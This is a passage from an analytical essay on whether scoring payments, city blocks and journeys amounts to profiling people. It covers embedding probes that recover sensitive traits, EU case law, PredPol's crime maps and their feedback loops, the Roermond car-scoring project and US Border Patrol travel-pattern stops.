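A model can pick up traits that nobody wanted it to learn. Song and Shmatikov (2019), in *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*, call this overlearning: a model trained for one simple task also learns to recognise sensitive attributes that are not part of the task. They showed it with probes, small models that predict a trait from another model's embedding. Anyone can run one in four steps:

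1. Gather people whose trait is known.
2. Feed their records to the model under test and keep the embeddings.
3. Train a small model to predict the trait from the embeddings alone.
4. Try it on people it has not seen, and compare the result with guessing.

One of their models used medical records of 55,000 patients, with age removed, to predict whether a standard estimate of mortality risk was above zero. A probe then put 32.5% of patients in the right one of nine age bands, while always guessing the most common band would have been right for 16%. They trained another model only to tell men's faces from women's. A probe on its embedding picked the right person out of 500 a third of the time, compared with 1.4% for guessing. They also trained sex classifiers on faces of a single race, and probes could still tell four races apart about as well as before. The classifiers had learned general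 features of faces, and the features that separate men from women also help to separate other groups.

These experiments used faces, medical records, photographs of places and online text, not payments. The case is if anything stronger for payments, because a foundation model's training task is already broad. Babaev and colleagues trained their model to give similar embeddings to two slices of the same person's payments and different embeddings to slices from different people. According to *Learning Transactions Representations for Information Management in Banks* (2024), this method explicitly encourages a model to describe the user as a whole rather than their state at one moment. Age and sex are obvious parts of that description, although the training uses no labels for either.

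On the same customers, a classifier that saw only Babaev and colleagues' embeddings predicted age group with 63.9% accuracy and sex with an AUC of 0.872, about the same as with the 1,000 hand-designed features. So the embeddings kept nearly everything the payments showed about age and sex. Babaev and colleagues recommend embeddings as a privacy measure because nobody can rebuild the exact payments from them. That may stop someone from learning what a customer bought on a particular day, but not from inferring the customer's sex. Newer methods recover slightly more, with about 66.5% accuracy for age group and an AUC of 0.90 for sex in *LATTE* (2025).

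*Open Banking Foundational Model* (Polleti, Santana and Fontes, 2025) is the study closest to the systems that score payments. The researchers trained a model at the payments company Trustly on the histories of 10 million North American bank accounts, then fitted 19 simple models to its embeddings. Some predicted payment risks, such as whether the account holder would dispute a debit as unauthorised or whether the account would be frozen. Others predicted sex, age band, home state, city, and which of the 50 most common first names the holder had. The simple model for sex generally improved the longer the main model trained, though that training consisted only of filling in hidden parts of payment records. How well it predicted sex is unknown, because Trustly published only relative scores, in which the best of four methods gets 1 and the worst gets 0. The language-style models that did best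 on sex and age ranked at or near the bottom on income and account balance.

Models can also memorise particular people's movements. Kouam, Boyadzhiev and Rieck (2026), in *Secrets Everywhere*, audited models that predict where somebody will go next and found that they had memorised individual locations, pairs of places and stretches of users' routes. The models memorised more about some users than others, depending on how regular their movements were, and this memorisation makes it easier for an outsider to extract the data.

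A successful probe still needs some interpretation, because the trait may be guessable from the task itself. If a disease mostly strikes the old, a model that detects the disease will reveal something about age however carefully its developers build it. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, who work on medical and face images, give a formula for how much the task alone gives away. For a yes-or-no task and a trait with two values, it is

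highest AUC from the task label alone = ½ + |β|/2,

where β is the difference between the two groups in how often the label is "yes". If 60% of old patients and 20% of young ones have the disease, β is 0.4 and the label alone gives an AUC of 0.7. A probe that reaches 0.87 must then have drawn on something else in the embedding.

Fraud is so rare that the labels carry almost no information about personal traits. If, for example, 0.2% of young customers' transfers and 0.1% of older customers' are fraudulent, then β is 0.001 and the ceiling is 0.5005. A probe that recovers age noticeably better than guessing has therefore found information that the fraud labels could not have supplied. That information might still be modest. The model's risk estimate, which also varies among honest customers, could be enough to explain the result.

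A failed probe is weaker evidence than a successful one. *Vectors Are Not Neutral* (2026) points out that results depend on which embedding the researcher takes and how powerful the probe is, so a stronger probe may recover a trait that a weaker one missed. Ostroukhov and colleagues fit probes in a couple of minutes to check whether Revolut's model suits a new task, and the same procedure would show whether it records a customer's sex. But a bank can only probe for traits it has labels for. It knows its customers' ages but usually has no record of their religion or ethnic origin, so it is least able to check for the traits that worry people most.

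### From the embedding to the score

Imagine an embedding with just two numbers: a, how often the customer pays late at night, and b, how much of her money goes on children's clothes. The last step of the fraud model computes

risk = 2a + 0b.

A probe for parenthood would do well, because b indicates who is a parent. But the fraud model multiplies b by zero, so changing it would never change the score. The same principle applies to real embeddings, which have hundreds of numbers or more. A probe can show that an embedding contains information about a trait, but not whether the layers that compute the score use it. Finding out requires a version of the swap test that changes only the trait.

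If parents in the example seldom pay late at night, they will get lower scores on average even though the model ignores b. A test that changes only b would miss this difference because it comes through a. Whether the difference should count as discrimination is a question about proxies.

Wang and colleagues asked a language model to rank 100 places by how likely a person was to go there next, for 1,000 Shenzhen residents, with and without the person's true age, sex, occupation and income. The top guess was right 18.5% of the time without these traits and 19.0% with them, a difference well within chance. Adding the traits still changed the model's first choice in 28% of cases, and giving it somebody else's traits lowered its accuracy from 20.4% to 15.0% on the 800 people tested this way. A smaller model trained directly on the same task did about as well with a stranger's traits as with the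 right ones.

The experiment shows that a model may have used a trait even if removing it does not reduce accuracy, which matters to anyone who audits a score. However, the researchers supplied the traits in the prompt, so the experiment does not show whether a model uses traits it has inferred from someone's movements.

The best evidence that fraud scores depend on personal facts comes from Revolut, and it concerns customer profiles rather than inferred traits. The profiles improved fraud detection in the small version of Revolut's model. They also raised a measure of credit-default prediction by 32%, but made the model slightly worse on one of two measures of predicting who would open a message from the bank. How much a score depends on personal facts therefore varies with the task, even within one family of models. None of these experiments tests whether a fraud score changes with a customer's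 age or sex when the model can infer them only from payments.

### When inferred traits count as sensitive data

Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits processing especially sensitive data unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. It covers racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, trade union membership, health, sex life, sexual orientation, genetic data, and biometric data used to identify someone. Age, sex, income and personality are not on the list, so most traits that researchers have recovered from payments and locations fall outside Article 9, though they remain personal data.

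The EU's Court of Justice has read the article broadly. Case C-184/20, decided in 2022, concerned a Lithuanian law that required the authorities to publish online the declarations of interests of people who ran publicly funded bodies. A declaration could name the person's spouse or partner. The Court held that publishing the name amounted to processing sensitive data, because a reader could deduce the person's sexual orientation from it.

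Case C-21/23, from 2024, concerned a German pharmacist who sold medicines on Amazon. Customers entered their name, their delivery address and the medicine they wanted. The Court held that these were health data, even when the medicine needed no prescription and whether or not the seller wanted to learn about anybody's health. A certain degree of probability that the medicine was for the customer was enough, even though the customer might be buying for somebody else.

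This approach is almost the reverse of the one in the AI Act guidelines, where much depends on the provider's objective. It can also apply to a single event. A monthly payment to a trade union or a weekly drive to a dialysis clinic reveals a trait on the list, even without any history or score for the person. A system that rates only the trip could then be processing sensitive data about the driver, even if its only purpose is to find smuggled goods.

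It is unclear how far these rulings extend. In both cases a human reader could deduce the trait in one step, from a partner's name or a medicine, whereas a bank might detect a health condition only after training a classifier on thousands of labelled customers. Neither ruling sets a minimum probability for an inference, and a classifier with an AUC of 0.7 makes many errors. If every statistical hint counted, almost any long payment history would be sensitive data and ordinary banking would need an exception. I doubt a court would go that far, but I see no obvious limit in the Court's reasoning that would prevent it.

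A leaked draft of the European Commission's Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law, would have limited Article 9 to data that directly reveal a sensitive trait, which would have undone much of both rulings. The Commission dropped that change from the version it published on 19 November 2025 and proposed a new exception for developing and operating AI. A developer using the exception would have to take steps to avoid collecting sensitive data and to remove any it found. If removal would take disproportionate effort, the developer could leave the data in place, provided that it kept them from influencing the system's outputs or reaching third parties. A bank that relied on this exception for a fraud model would need to show that the score does not depend on the sensitive data, which a probe alone cannot show.

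## Does scoring a place amount to scoring the people who live there?

A payment comes from somebody's account and a lorry has a driver, but a city block isn't tied to any one person. Crime maps should therefore be the easiest case for a law that separates scoring events from profiling people, and the AI Act treats them that way. Campaigners wanted the Act to ban predictive policing, but the final text did not ban the place-based kind (Sharma, 2024, *To Be, Or Not To Be?*). In the United States, Oakland and Santa Cruz banned predictive policing, and the Los Angeles police shelved some of their systems.

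Critics of the maps argue that a score for a block is really a score for its residents. Whether they are right depends on what goes into the score and how the police use it.

### How a model ranks city blocks

The best-documented system is PredPol, which academics at the University of California, Los Angeles, developed, and whose company renamed itself Geolitica in 2021. Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, describe the version that police tried in Los Angeles and in Kent, England. The software divides a police district into squares of 150 by 150 metres, about the size of a city block. Once a day it takes the past 365 days of crime reports, each with a type, an address and a time, and computes an expected crime rate for every square n at time t:

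λₙ(t) = μₙ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

The background rate μₙ reflects whatever attracts thieves to the square year-round. The sum adds a contribution for each earlier crime in the square, at time tᵢ. That contribution starts at θω and fades at a rate set by ω. The parameter θ is the average number of further crimes that one crime triggers. Seismologists use the same kind of equation for earthquakes and their aftershocks. It suits burglary because burglaries tend to follow one another closely in place and time, a pattern criminologists call near-repeat victimisation.

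Suppose θ is 0.2 and ω is 0.1 per day. A square beside a railway station has a background rate of 0.012 crimes a day, about four a year, and a quiet residential square has 0.002, less than one a year. A burglary in the quiet square immediately raises that square's rate by 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02, to 0.022, which is higher than the station square's. After a week the quiet square's rate has fallen to about 0.012, level with the station square's, and after a month it is 0.003.

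Nobody records which past crimes were aftershocks, so the software has to estimate which ones were. It starts with a guess at the parameters, computes the probability that each crime was triggered by an earlier one, uses those probabilities to improve the parameters, and repeats until the parameters barely change. The 20 squares with the highest rates then go on a map for the next shift of officers.

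The map changes slowly. In one Los Angeles division, 97% of the flagged squares were flagged again the next day, and 62% were still on the map 30 days later. A resident of a flagged block can therefore expect the extra patrols to continue for weeks.

### Residents as inputs

The equation contains no information about residents. The swap test works here too. If everybody on the block moved out and other people moved in, but the incidents stayed the same, PredPol's score would not change. But Mohler and colleagues mention other crime models that include an area's demographics and income levels, and scores from those models would change. The law may not distinguish between the two kinds of model. In the European Commission's view, analysing groups without personal data is not profiling, so a map could rate a block as dangerous because poor people live there and still count as place-based.

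Personal data can also enter a map directly. In the trials, human analysts competed with the software by choosing their own squares, and the analyst in Kent relied mainly on where prolific offenders and their associates lived and worked. A square drawn around a known burglar's flat is a prediction about the burglar. If an AI system chose squares this way, its output would still be a map, but recital 42's assurance would not cover it.

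Even a model that uses only incidents depends on people indirectly. A crime is recorded only when somebody reports it or an officer discovers it, and rates of reporting and discovery vary between neighbourhoods.

### Feedback from patrols to the map

Kristian Lum and William Isaac of the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), a research organisation, ran PredPol's published algorithm on Oakland's police records of drug crime. They compared the result with an estimate, based on a national health survey, of where the city's drug users lived. The software would mostly have sent officers to Black and Latino neighbourhoods, although surveys show that people of all races use drugs at similar rates. In her summary of the work, *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias* (HRDAG, 2016), Lum concluded that such software may amplify biases already present in policing.

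The estimate could be wrong because people do not necessarily buy or use drugs near their homes. HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* responds that about 65% of the records concerned possession, which is more likely than dealing to happen near home. HRDAG adds that one finding does not depend on the estimate. When the researchers assumed that officers would find extra crime wherever the software sent them, the software recommended the same places more and more.

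*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) proves why this happens in a simplified model. A jar holds red balls for district A and black balls for district B. Each morning a police department with one officer draws a ball, sends the officer to that district and puts the ball back. If the officer discovers a crime, the department adds another ball of the same colour. Suppose a visit to A has a 10% chance of turning up a crime and a visit to B has an 11% chance. Ideally A would get 48% of the visits and B 52%. But the share of black balls approaches 100%, so in the long run the officer almost always goes to B. Each visit to B can add a black ball, while crimes in A go unrecorded when the officer is in B.

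This result assumes that the records contain only crimes that officers discover. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, reply that most place-based systems use crimes that the public reports, such as burglary and robbery, which victims can report whether or not a patrol is nearby. The reply has force, because Ensign and colleagues' own formula then gives shares that are wrong but nowhere near 100%. If reports from the public and discoveries by officers count equally, and victims in both districts report at the true rate, A's long-run share is 46.4% when it should be 47.6%. Of the two Oakland districts with the most recorded incidents, the busier one gets about 60% of the patrols when it should get 56.7%.

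Two things limit the reply. When Ensign and colleagues simulated PredPol itself instead of the jar, it still seemed prone to runaway feedback even with many public reports. Victims also report crime at different rates in different places. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) reviews an earlier simulation of Bogotá. In that simulation, the models flagged fewer squares in districts where victims seldom called the police, regardless of how much crime there was, so residents of such places get too few patrols.

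Ensign and colleagues also propose correcting the problem by discarding some of the crimes officers discover, in proportion to how often they visit. If officers spend 90% of their days in A, the department keeps only one in ten of the crimes they discover there. In the simulations, this brought patrols close to the correct shares, though the method too relies on accurate crime reporting.

Semsar and colleagues compared PredPol, a predictive policing program, with the older method of mapping where crimes have recently clustered. They simulated 300 days of policing in Baltimore with PredPol and two such maps, one using a month of records and the other a year, in eight settings that varied the number of officers, the type of crime and whether victims reported. All three methods developed feedback loops. PredPol was the most accurate on average in seven settings and had the smallest gap in police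 presence between Black and White neighbourhoods in five. The researchers conclude that PredPol's bias grew faster, but the one-month map's bias grew fastest in five settings. When the simulation used all types of crime, the year-long map and PredPol shifted policing towards White neighbourhoods, the opposite of what Lum and Isaac found in Oakland. The study treats recorded crime as all crime, so it cannot show how skewed the records were. But it suggests that the direction of the bias depends on the city and on which offences police include in the data.

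### Where PredPol's predictions fell

The Markup (2021), a news organisation that investigates technology, analysed 5.9 million PredPol crime predictions for 38 American cities and counties, which the company had left unprotected online. In 25 of the 38 jurisdictions, the 5% of neighbourhoods with the most predictions had a higher share of Black residents than the jurisdiction as a whole. They had a higher share of low-income households in 27 jurisdictions and a higher share of White residents in only eight. Across all neighbourhoods, the link between the number of predictions and race was weaker, with a median correlation of 0.16 for the share of Black residents and −0.26 for the share of White residents.

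PredPol does not use race as an input, and the company cited this as a protection against civil rights violations. The figures show that the predictions can still correlate with race. They do not show that the predictions were wrong, because The Markup compared them with who lived in a neighbourhood, not with how often its residents were victims of crime. A study led by one of the company's founders estimated that in Indianapolis the software would have given Latino residents two to four times as much patrol as White residents. The researchers found a way to reduce the gap with some loss of accuracy, but the company did not adopt it, saying it would reduce protection for the neighbourhoods with the highest rates of victimisation.

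The best argument for treating a burglary map as a service to residents is that the people living in the areas it flags are mostly potential victims, and some of them may want the patrols. This argument depends on the map being accurate and on the police treating residents as people to protect.

### The field trials

Mohler and colleagues provide the main evidence that the maps work. Every day the software and a police analyst each chose 20 squares per shift. In tests where officers did not see the software's map, the researchers counted how many later crimes fell inside each set of squares:

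| Police division | Crimes in the software's squares | Crimes in the analyst's squares | Crimes in random squares | Software's squares that had a crime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maidstone, Kent | 9.8% | 6.8% | 0.1% | about 2.6% |
| Sevenoaks, Kent | 6.8% | 4.0% | 0.1% | about 1.7% |
| Southwest, Los Angeles | 4.7% | 2.1% | 1.0% | about 1.0% |

The last column gives the positive predictive value, the share of flagged items that involve wrongdoing, calculated from the numbers of squares and crimes that Mohler and colleagues report. In Southwest the software predicted more than twice as much crime as the analyst, yet about 99 of every 100 flagged squares had no recorded burglary, car theft or theft from a car during the shift.

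The Markup's *Predictive policing software terrible at predicting crimes* (2023) reports a later test in Plainfield, New Jersey. Of 23,631 predictions from 2018 for places that officers did not patrol, fewer than 100 matched a reported crime of the predicted type, a success rate below 0.5%. The success rate for burglary was 0.1%. The Markup's *How we assessed the accuracy of predictive policing software* (2023) explains that the journalists excluded patrolled places because a patrol might have prevented the crime. They could test only Plainfield because no other department shared enough data on where its officers had gone.

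The Plainfield and Los Angeles results are closer than they look because they measure different things. Mohler and colleagues report the share of crimes that fell in flagged squares, while The Markup reports the share of predictions that came true. By The Markup's measure, about 1% of the Los Angeles software's predictions came true, which was still nearly five times the rate for random squares. The Markup's figure does not show whether Geolitica beat chance in Plainfield, but it does show that a flag there gave an officer very little reason to expect a crime.

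In the field trial, the researchers randomly chose each day whether officers in three Los Angeles divisions got the software's map or the analyst's. The two maps looked identical, and the officers did not know there were two kinds. On days with the software's map, every 1,000 minutes of patrol in the flagged squares was associated with about one fewer crime in the division, a 7.4% reduction at average patrol levels. The reduction with the analysts' maps was about half as large and could have been due to chance.

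The lottery decided which map the officers used but not how long they spent in the squares. They patrolled them when they had time to spare, and they have less of it on days with many emergency calls. Some of the link between patrols and low crime may therefore exist because officers have more time to patrol on quiet days. The comparison between the two maps does not have this problem, but the difference between them is smaller than its margin of error. Brantingham and colleagues, two of whom worked on the original trial, accept that the estimated difference is too imprecise to conclude that the software reduced crime more than the analysts did.

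Five of the seven researchers behind the Los Angeles trial disclosed that they had founded PredPol or sat on its board. An independent randomised trial in Shreveport, Louisiana, by the research organisation RAND found no meaningful drop in property crime, according to R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6*. RAND tested a different model, so its result does not contradict the Los Angeles one, but it weakens the general case that place-based prediction reduces crime.

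### Arrests during the Los Angeles trial

Brantingham and colleagues used the same trial to test whether the software led to biased arrests. Across whole divisions, neither the number of arrests nor their ethnic breakdown differed significantly between the two kinds of day. Inside the flagged squares, arrests about doubled on the software's days. These are their figures for the three divisions added together:

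| Arrests inside flagged squares | Analyst's map | Software's map |
|---|---|---|
| Black people | 82 | 182 |
| Latino people | 67 | 112 |
| White people | 20 | 32 |
| Total | 169 | 326 |

Reported crime can explain the increase in arrests, since it was two to three times as high in the squares the software selected. Arrests per crime were the same or lower, and the ethnic breakdown of arrests inside the squares did not change significantly. This is the only direct evidence from a real deployment on who gets arrested, and it counts against the claim that PredPol's software made policing in Los Angeles more discriminatory.

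However, the trial could detect only some kinds of harm. It compared two ways of choosing squares, so any bias that the software shared with the analysts would not appear in the results. There were also few arrests inside the squares. In Southwest, where most of them took place, the share of arrests that were of Black people rose from 70% to 76%, but with so few arrests a test would miss a real rise of ten percentage points about half the time. Each division also took part for less than nine months, so a slow feedback loop had little time to develop.

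Most importantly, the researchers counted arrests, not stops. Los Angeles police have about 1.5 million contacts with the public a year, and about 24,000 of them end in arrest. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge that the software could have led to more stops and searches without more arrests, though they think this is unlikely. They also warn that their result may not hold if the police use data on drug offences or arrests, or add personal information to the predictions.

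### One map and three uses

Suppose that a map built only from burglary reports flags one square for Friday evening. Carl lives in a block of flats there.

The police could use the map to plan patrols. When a sergeant sends a car to the square, nobody has assessed Carl, and the car would still come if he had moved out last week. The European Commission has this use in mind when it places crime maps outside the ban. Carl may be stopped or watched more often as a result, but the decision to send the car is not a judgment about him in particular. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (Jorgensen, Reilly and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar intuition among 30 police officers, community representatives and academics in Britain, who worked in groups. All three groups that rated crime maps called them a medium risk, acceptable only in specific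 contexts and with rigorous checks, while all four that rated software for predicting which individuals will offend called it unacceptable. The organisers had recruited mainly people who already worked on racial bias in policing, so this is not a survey of public opinion.

Scoring a place can amount to scoring its residents when few people live there. Sevenoaks division covers 370 square kilometres, much of it countryside, and a 150-metre square there might contain a single farmhouse, so a score for that square would be close to a score for one household.

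The police could also add the square's score to Carl's file. Software would match his address to the square and use its score to rate how likely he is to offend. Once it makes that link, Carl himself is being scored, and the European Commission considers the system person-based. A swap test leads to the same conclusion, because changing Carl's address while keeping his record fixed changes his score. The ban applies if the rating is based solely on his address and similar traits. The link takes one database query, so a police force could quickly turn a lawful map into a prohibited system.

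The hard case is when an officer stops Carl in the flagged square because the map shows that burglaries are likely there. The ban probably doesn't cover this, because profiling requires automated processing of personal data and the software processed nothing about Carl. It rated only the square, and the officer made the step from the place to the person. A lawyer could argue that the stop is covered, because the ban applies to using an AI system as well as selling one, and the officer used the map to assess Carl. The answer might be different if the officer's phone checked Carl's identity and displayed the square's score beside his name, although the officer would be acting on the same information.

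The map is also poor evidence against Carl. In Southwest, about 1% of the flagged squares had a recorded target crime during a 12-hour shift. If 200 people pass through such a square during the shift and one of them commits the crime, a randomly chosen passer-by has about a 1 in 20,000 chance of being the offender. In a random square, the chance is about 1 in 94,000. Carl is therefore nearly five times as likely to be the offender in a flagged square, but he is still almost certainly innocent. This would be true even if unreported crimes made the true number of crimes several times higher.

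The officer would have a much better reason to stop him if he were trying the doors of parked cars. The European Commission draws a similar distinction when it allows software that classifies suspicious behaviour in a crowd if a human meaningfully reviews the result, because the assessment then rests on what somebody did. But an officer who sees a man trying car doors doesn't need the map. The map matters most when the officer has little else to go on, which is when the stop is hardest to justify.

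Nobody knows how often this happens. In the Los Angeles trial, commanders told officers to "get in the box" and let them decide what to do there. The researchers recorded how many minutes officers spent in the squares and whom they arrested, but not whom they stopped or why.

A stop can also let the square's score affect Carl's police file, even if no software links the two. The officer records his name, the time and the place, which gives Carl a police contact he would not have had if he lived a few streets away. If another system later rates him partly on his police contacts, this one will seem to reflect his own conduct.

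## Does scoring a journey stay separate from judging the traveller?

A resident can escape a flagged block's score by moving away, but a journey is always tied to somebody. The more closely it is tied to one person, the harder it is to score the movement without judging that person. How close the tie is depends on what is moving. Many people handle a container between the factory and the shop, a car usually has one or two regular drivers, and an airline booking names its passenger.

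### Containers and consignments

Customs systems mostly score shipments. An officer can check most of the data the European Commission lists for these systems, such as the container number, routing and payment method, without knowing who ordered the goods.

The separation holds well for containers. A container's score does not change if another driver takes over. The importer is usually a company, so its trading history does not describe any particular employee. Mistakes also do less harm, because officers can open the container, find ordinary goods such as tiles, and close it again.

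The separation holds less well when the importer is one person. Suppose, with invented figures, that one consignment in 200 breaks the rules, and that a wrong declared weight is ten times as common among those consignments as among the rest. Dora, a sole trader, imports tiles in a container that weighs more than she declared. From the weight alone, the odds of a breach are 10 to 199, a chance of about 5%. If Dora also has earlier customs breaches, and such a record is four times as common among offenders, the odds rise to 40 to 199, a chance of about 17%. That increase comes from information about Dora rather than about the tiles.

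There is a reasonable case for counting Dora's record, because an earlier breach is something she did, and under recital 42 people should be judged on their actual behaviour. The pattern of her consignments is harder to treat as a fact about goods. Because she runs the business alone, the pattern shows how she works, much as the frequency of payments in Ben's account describes Ben.

Suspicion about cargo can also become suspicion of the person carrying it. Tau and Burke (2025), in *Border Patrol monitoring drivers and detaining those with ‘suspicious’ travel patterns*, an Associated Press investigation, describe the case of Lorenzo Gutierrez Lugo, who delivered furniture and clothing from the United States to families in Mexico. A police officer in Kingsville, Texas, stopped him in February 2025 for driving 50 miles an hour in a 45 zone, but the real reason was a request from the US Border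 Patrol, which said that his truck and trailer could contain contraband. Officers questioned him about his route, using data from number-plate readers, and searched the truck. They found no contraband, but the Kingsville officer arrested him on suspicion of money laundering because he was carrying thousands of dollars in cash. His employer said that the money came from customers. Prosecutors never charged him, and the employer estimates that the case cost $20,000 in legal fees.

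The tip concerned a trailer, and the police arrested the driver. A tool that looks for anomalies in commercial transport could have produced the same tip, and the Commission's draft leaves such tools off the high-risk list.

### Points for cars in Roermond

According to the Thomson Reuters Foundation (2021), the Dutch police ran an experiment called the Sensing project in Roermond from January 2019 to October 2020. The city is on the German border and has an outlet shopping centre that attracts eight million visitors a year. Cameras in and around the city recorded passing cars, and software gave each car points for matching a profile of pickpockets and shoplifters. Patrol officers received a "hit" when a car's total exceeded a threshold.

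The police kept the weights secret. Amnesty International's *We Sense Trouble* (2020) pieced together the likely criteria from police documents, news reports and interviews with officers:

| Fact about the car | How the police could obtain it | Connection to the people inside |
|---|---|---|
| Romanian number plate | Plate-reading cameras | Usually the driver's nationality |
| Route from Germany towards the shopping centre | Several cameras in sequence | Where they came from |
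| Several passengers | Experimental radar sensors | Whether they travelled as a group |
| White German rental car, three to five years old | Cameras that detect model, colour and year | The police's picture of what such thieves drive |
| Stolen car, false plates or an earlier link to crime | Police databases | A record, perhaps of another driver |

The rule about Romanian plates gave points for something close to nationality. Officers later said that Eastern European thieves seldom drove cars with Eastern European plates and mostly used German ones. By August 2020 the officers had switched the rule off as too generic.

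Removing it did not make the system neutral, because the police had defined the system's target partly by nationality. They wanted to catch "mobile bandits", a category that excluded anyone who was Dutch, born in the Netherlands or registered as living there. They also left out Belgian and German suspects, assuming they did not belong to mobile bandit networks. Between 2010 and 2014 the police recorded 1,854 suspects of shoplifting or pickpocketing in Roermond. Of these, 1,106 were Dutch and only 313 (17%) fitted the definition of a mobile bandit. Even if the system had used only a car's colour and route, it would still have been designed to find that group.

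A swap test would have missed the judgement about people, because putting the same number of other people in the same car on the same road would not have changed the points. The police made that judgement before the scoring, when they defined the target, and again after it, when officers looked at the occupants before deciding whether to stop them. Amnesty International found that in this last step officers relied on their own idea of what a mobile bandit looks like.

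A mistaken hit could also make another more likely. When officers followed up a hit, the control room recorded a link between the car and mobile banditry. The link remained even if the people inside had done nothing, and it could add points to the car's score on its next visit. If the car was a rental, the next customer would come under suspicion.

Amnesty International is a campaigning organisation, but its strongest figures come from an internal police study. Its evidence about the stops themselves is weaker, because the police kept poor records of them and did not record ethnicity. Nobody can therefore measure how often officers singled out Roma, the group that the internal study associated with mobile banditry. The poor records also leave the police without evidence that the project worked, and they conceded that its design could not show whether it prevented theft. When they did evaluate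 a stop, they assumed that they had deterred a thief if the car then left the city.

An earlier Dutch police project, Moelander, selected cars with Central and Eastern European plates for checks. In June 2020 the Court of Appeal of 's-Hertogenbosch held that this was unjustified unequal treatment of the occupants on grounds of nationality or origin.

The AI Act's ban came too late for Roermond, and may not have applied anyway. The software scored cars, but its purpose was to tell the police that the people inside had probably come to steal. A hit for a white rental car with four people in it would rest entirely on a profile of a type of person, whereas a hit for a stolen car would rest on an objective fact. The police might also argue that simple rules with weights that officers set by hand are not an AI system.

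### Suspicious travel patterns in the United States

The US Border Patrol follows drivers across the country, whereas Roermond's cameras watched one city. Tau and Burke based their account of the US programme on interviews with eight former officials and thousands of pages of documents. Cameras, some of them hidden in traffic barrels, photograph number plates along the borders and deep inside the country. An algorithm flags vehicles based on their origin, destination and route. Agents may then alert local police, who find a traffic offence that justifies a stop. Police call these "whisper" or "wall" stops because they conceal the real reason for stopping the driver.

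The Border Patrol has treated back roads, rental cars and short trips to the border region as suspicious. Former officials said it also learned to build a "pattern of life" for vehicles and check whether drivers were avoiding its checkpoints. Tau and Burke could not establish how the algorithm defines a quick turnaround or an odd route. Nobody outside the agency knows whether the algorithm learned its patterns from past seizures or applies thresholds that agents chose. The number of drivers it has flagged is also unknown.

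US Customs and Border Protection (CBP), the Border Patrol's parent agency, says it uses plate readers to identify threats and disrupt criminal networks under a "stringent, multi-layered policy framework". It declines to describe how it uses them, citing national security.

The evidence on accuracy is poor. One former agent claimed that the programme in California found contraband 85% of the time once he had learned which patterns to look for. Another former official from a different sector knew of no successful interception that relied on plate patterns alone. A Texas deputy who had searched a car and found nothing said "nine times out of 10, this is what happens". All three were speaking from memory, and their recollections can't replace a count of stops and finds.

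The car that the deputy searched belonged to Alek Schott, who sells oilfield supplies. In 2022 he drove from Houston to Carrizo Springs, near the Mexican border, stayed overnight and drove back. Federal agents knew about the trip and the hotel, and that he had met a female colleague there in the morning. The deputy said Schott had drifted out of his lane, but dashcam footage contradicted this. Schott sued, and a Texas jury sided with him, according to Stanley (2026) in *Police Are Increasingly Pulling People Over Because AI Deems Their Driving Patterns Suspicious*, an American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) article.

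Stanley describes similar cases. Police stopped a man who drove back and forth between Wisconsin and Michigan, where marijuana is legal. Border officers questioned a Californian grandmother about how much time she spent in casinos, apparently because of where she had driven. Grace Knowles told Stanley that on a road trip from Virginia in September 2025, an officer pulled her over for staying too long in the left lane. The officer later said that a scan of her plate had shown suspicious travel patterns, and he showed her a map of where cameras had recorded her car.

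Her account is the only evidence for that stop. The officer said he was from the FBI, Stanley thinks the Border Patrol's programme may have been behind it, and it is unclear what software he used. A handful of cases also cannot show how common such stops are, but they do show the reasons people can have behind a travel pattern. Schott had a meeting, and Knowles was between jobs and wanted to see the country.

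A second Border Patrol programme can pick out drivers by their financial activity instead of their routes. In September 2026 404 Media's *A Secretive DHS ‘Predictive Policing’ Unit is Analyzing Americans’ Financial Habits* revealed the Predictive Intelligence Targeting Teams at the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), to which CBP belongs. Gizmodo's *The U.S. Government Is Using Your Financial Data* summarises the main case, in which a state police sergeant stopped Kyle Olson as he drove across Montana in May, officially for an obstructed number plate. A Border Patrol analyst had sent the sergeant a tip after finding "financial activity patterns commonly associated with illicit narcotics activity" and looking up Olson's earlier arrests. Police charged Olson with driving under the influence and later with possessing marijuana with intent to distribute it.

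This is much closer to person-level scoring than anything in Roermond, because the analyst started with one man's finances and criminal record, and the journey only provided the opportunity to stop him. But it is not clear that anybody computed a score, because the government document Olson received during his court case describes an analyst who reviewed databases. Techdirt's *DHS Feeding Citizens’ Bank Records To Predictive Policing Units* (2026) infers that the government feeds bank records in bulk to an algorithm, which goes beyond what the document shows. CBP told reporters that the teams use "intelligence-informed analysis", according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *CBP is surveilling and detaining drivers with suspicious driving patterns*. CBP would not tell 404 Media what financial activity it monitors or whether it obtains warrants.

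### Are number-plate readers vehicle-focused?

European law does not govern the Border Patrol, but the agency's programme is a good test of the Commission's view that number-plate readers are "vehicle-focused, not person-focused". Each reading records a plate, a place and a time. What those readings describe depends on how many the police combine.

| Question | Data needed | What the answer describes |
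|---|---|---|
| Is this car on a list of stolen cars? | One reading and the list | The car |
| Did this car make a quick trip to the border and back? | At least two readings of the same plate | Where its driver went, and for how long |
| Which cars often travel with this one? | Many readings of many plates | Whom its driver probably knows |

The Commission's phrase fits the first question. Greenwood (2026), in *Police using AI to flag 'suspicious' drivers who haven't broken law*, counts finding stolen cars among the legitimate uses of the technology. A system that only looks for stolen cars can delete every reading that does not match its list of them.

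Answering the other two questions requires a history. Schott's southbound and northbound trips were each ordinary. Only the interval between them looked suspicious, and the software could compute it only by using the plate to connect the two trips. This is again the difference between s(e) and s(e, h), with the plate playing the role of the account number. If a car based in Carrizo Springs had passed the same northbound camera at the same moment, that would not have looked like the end of a quick trip.

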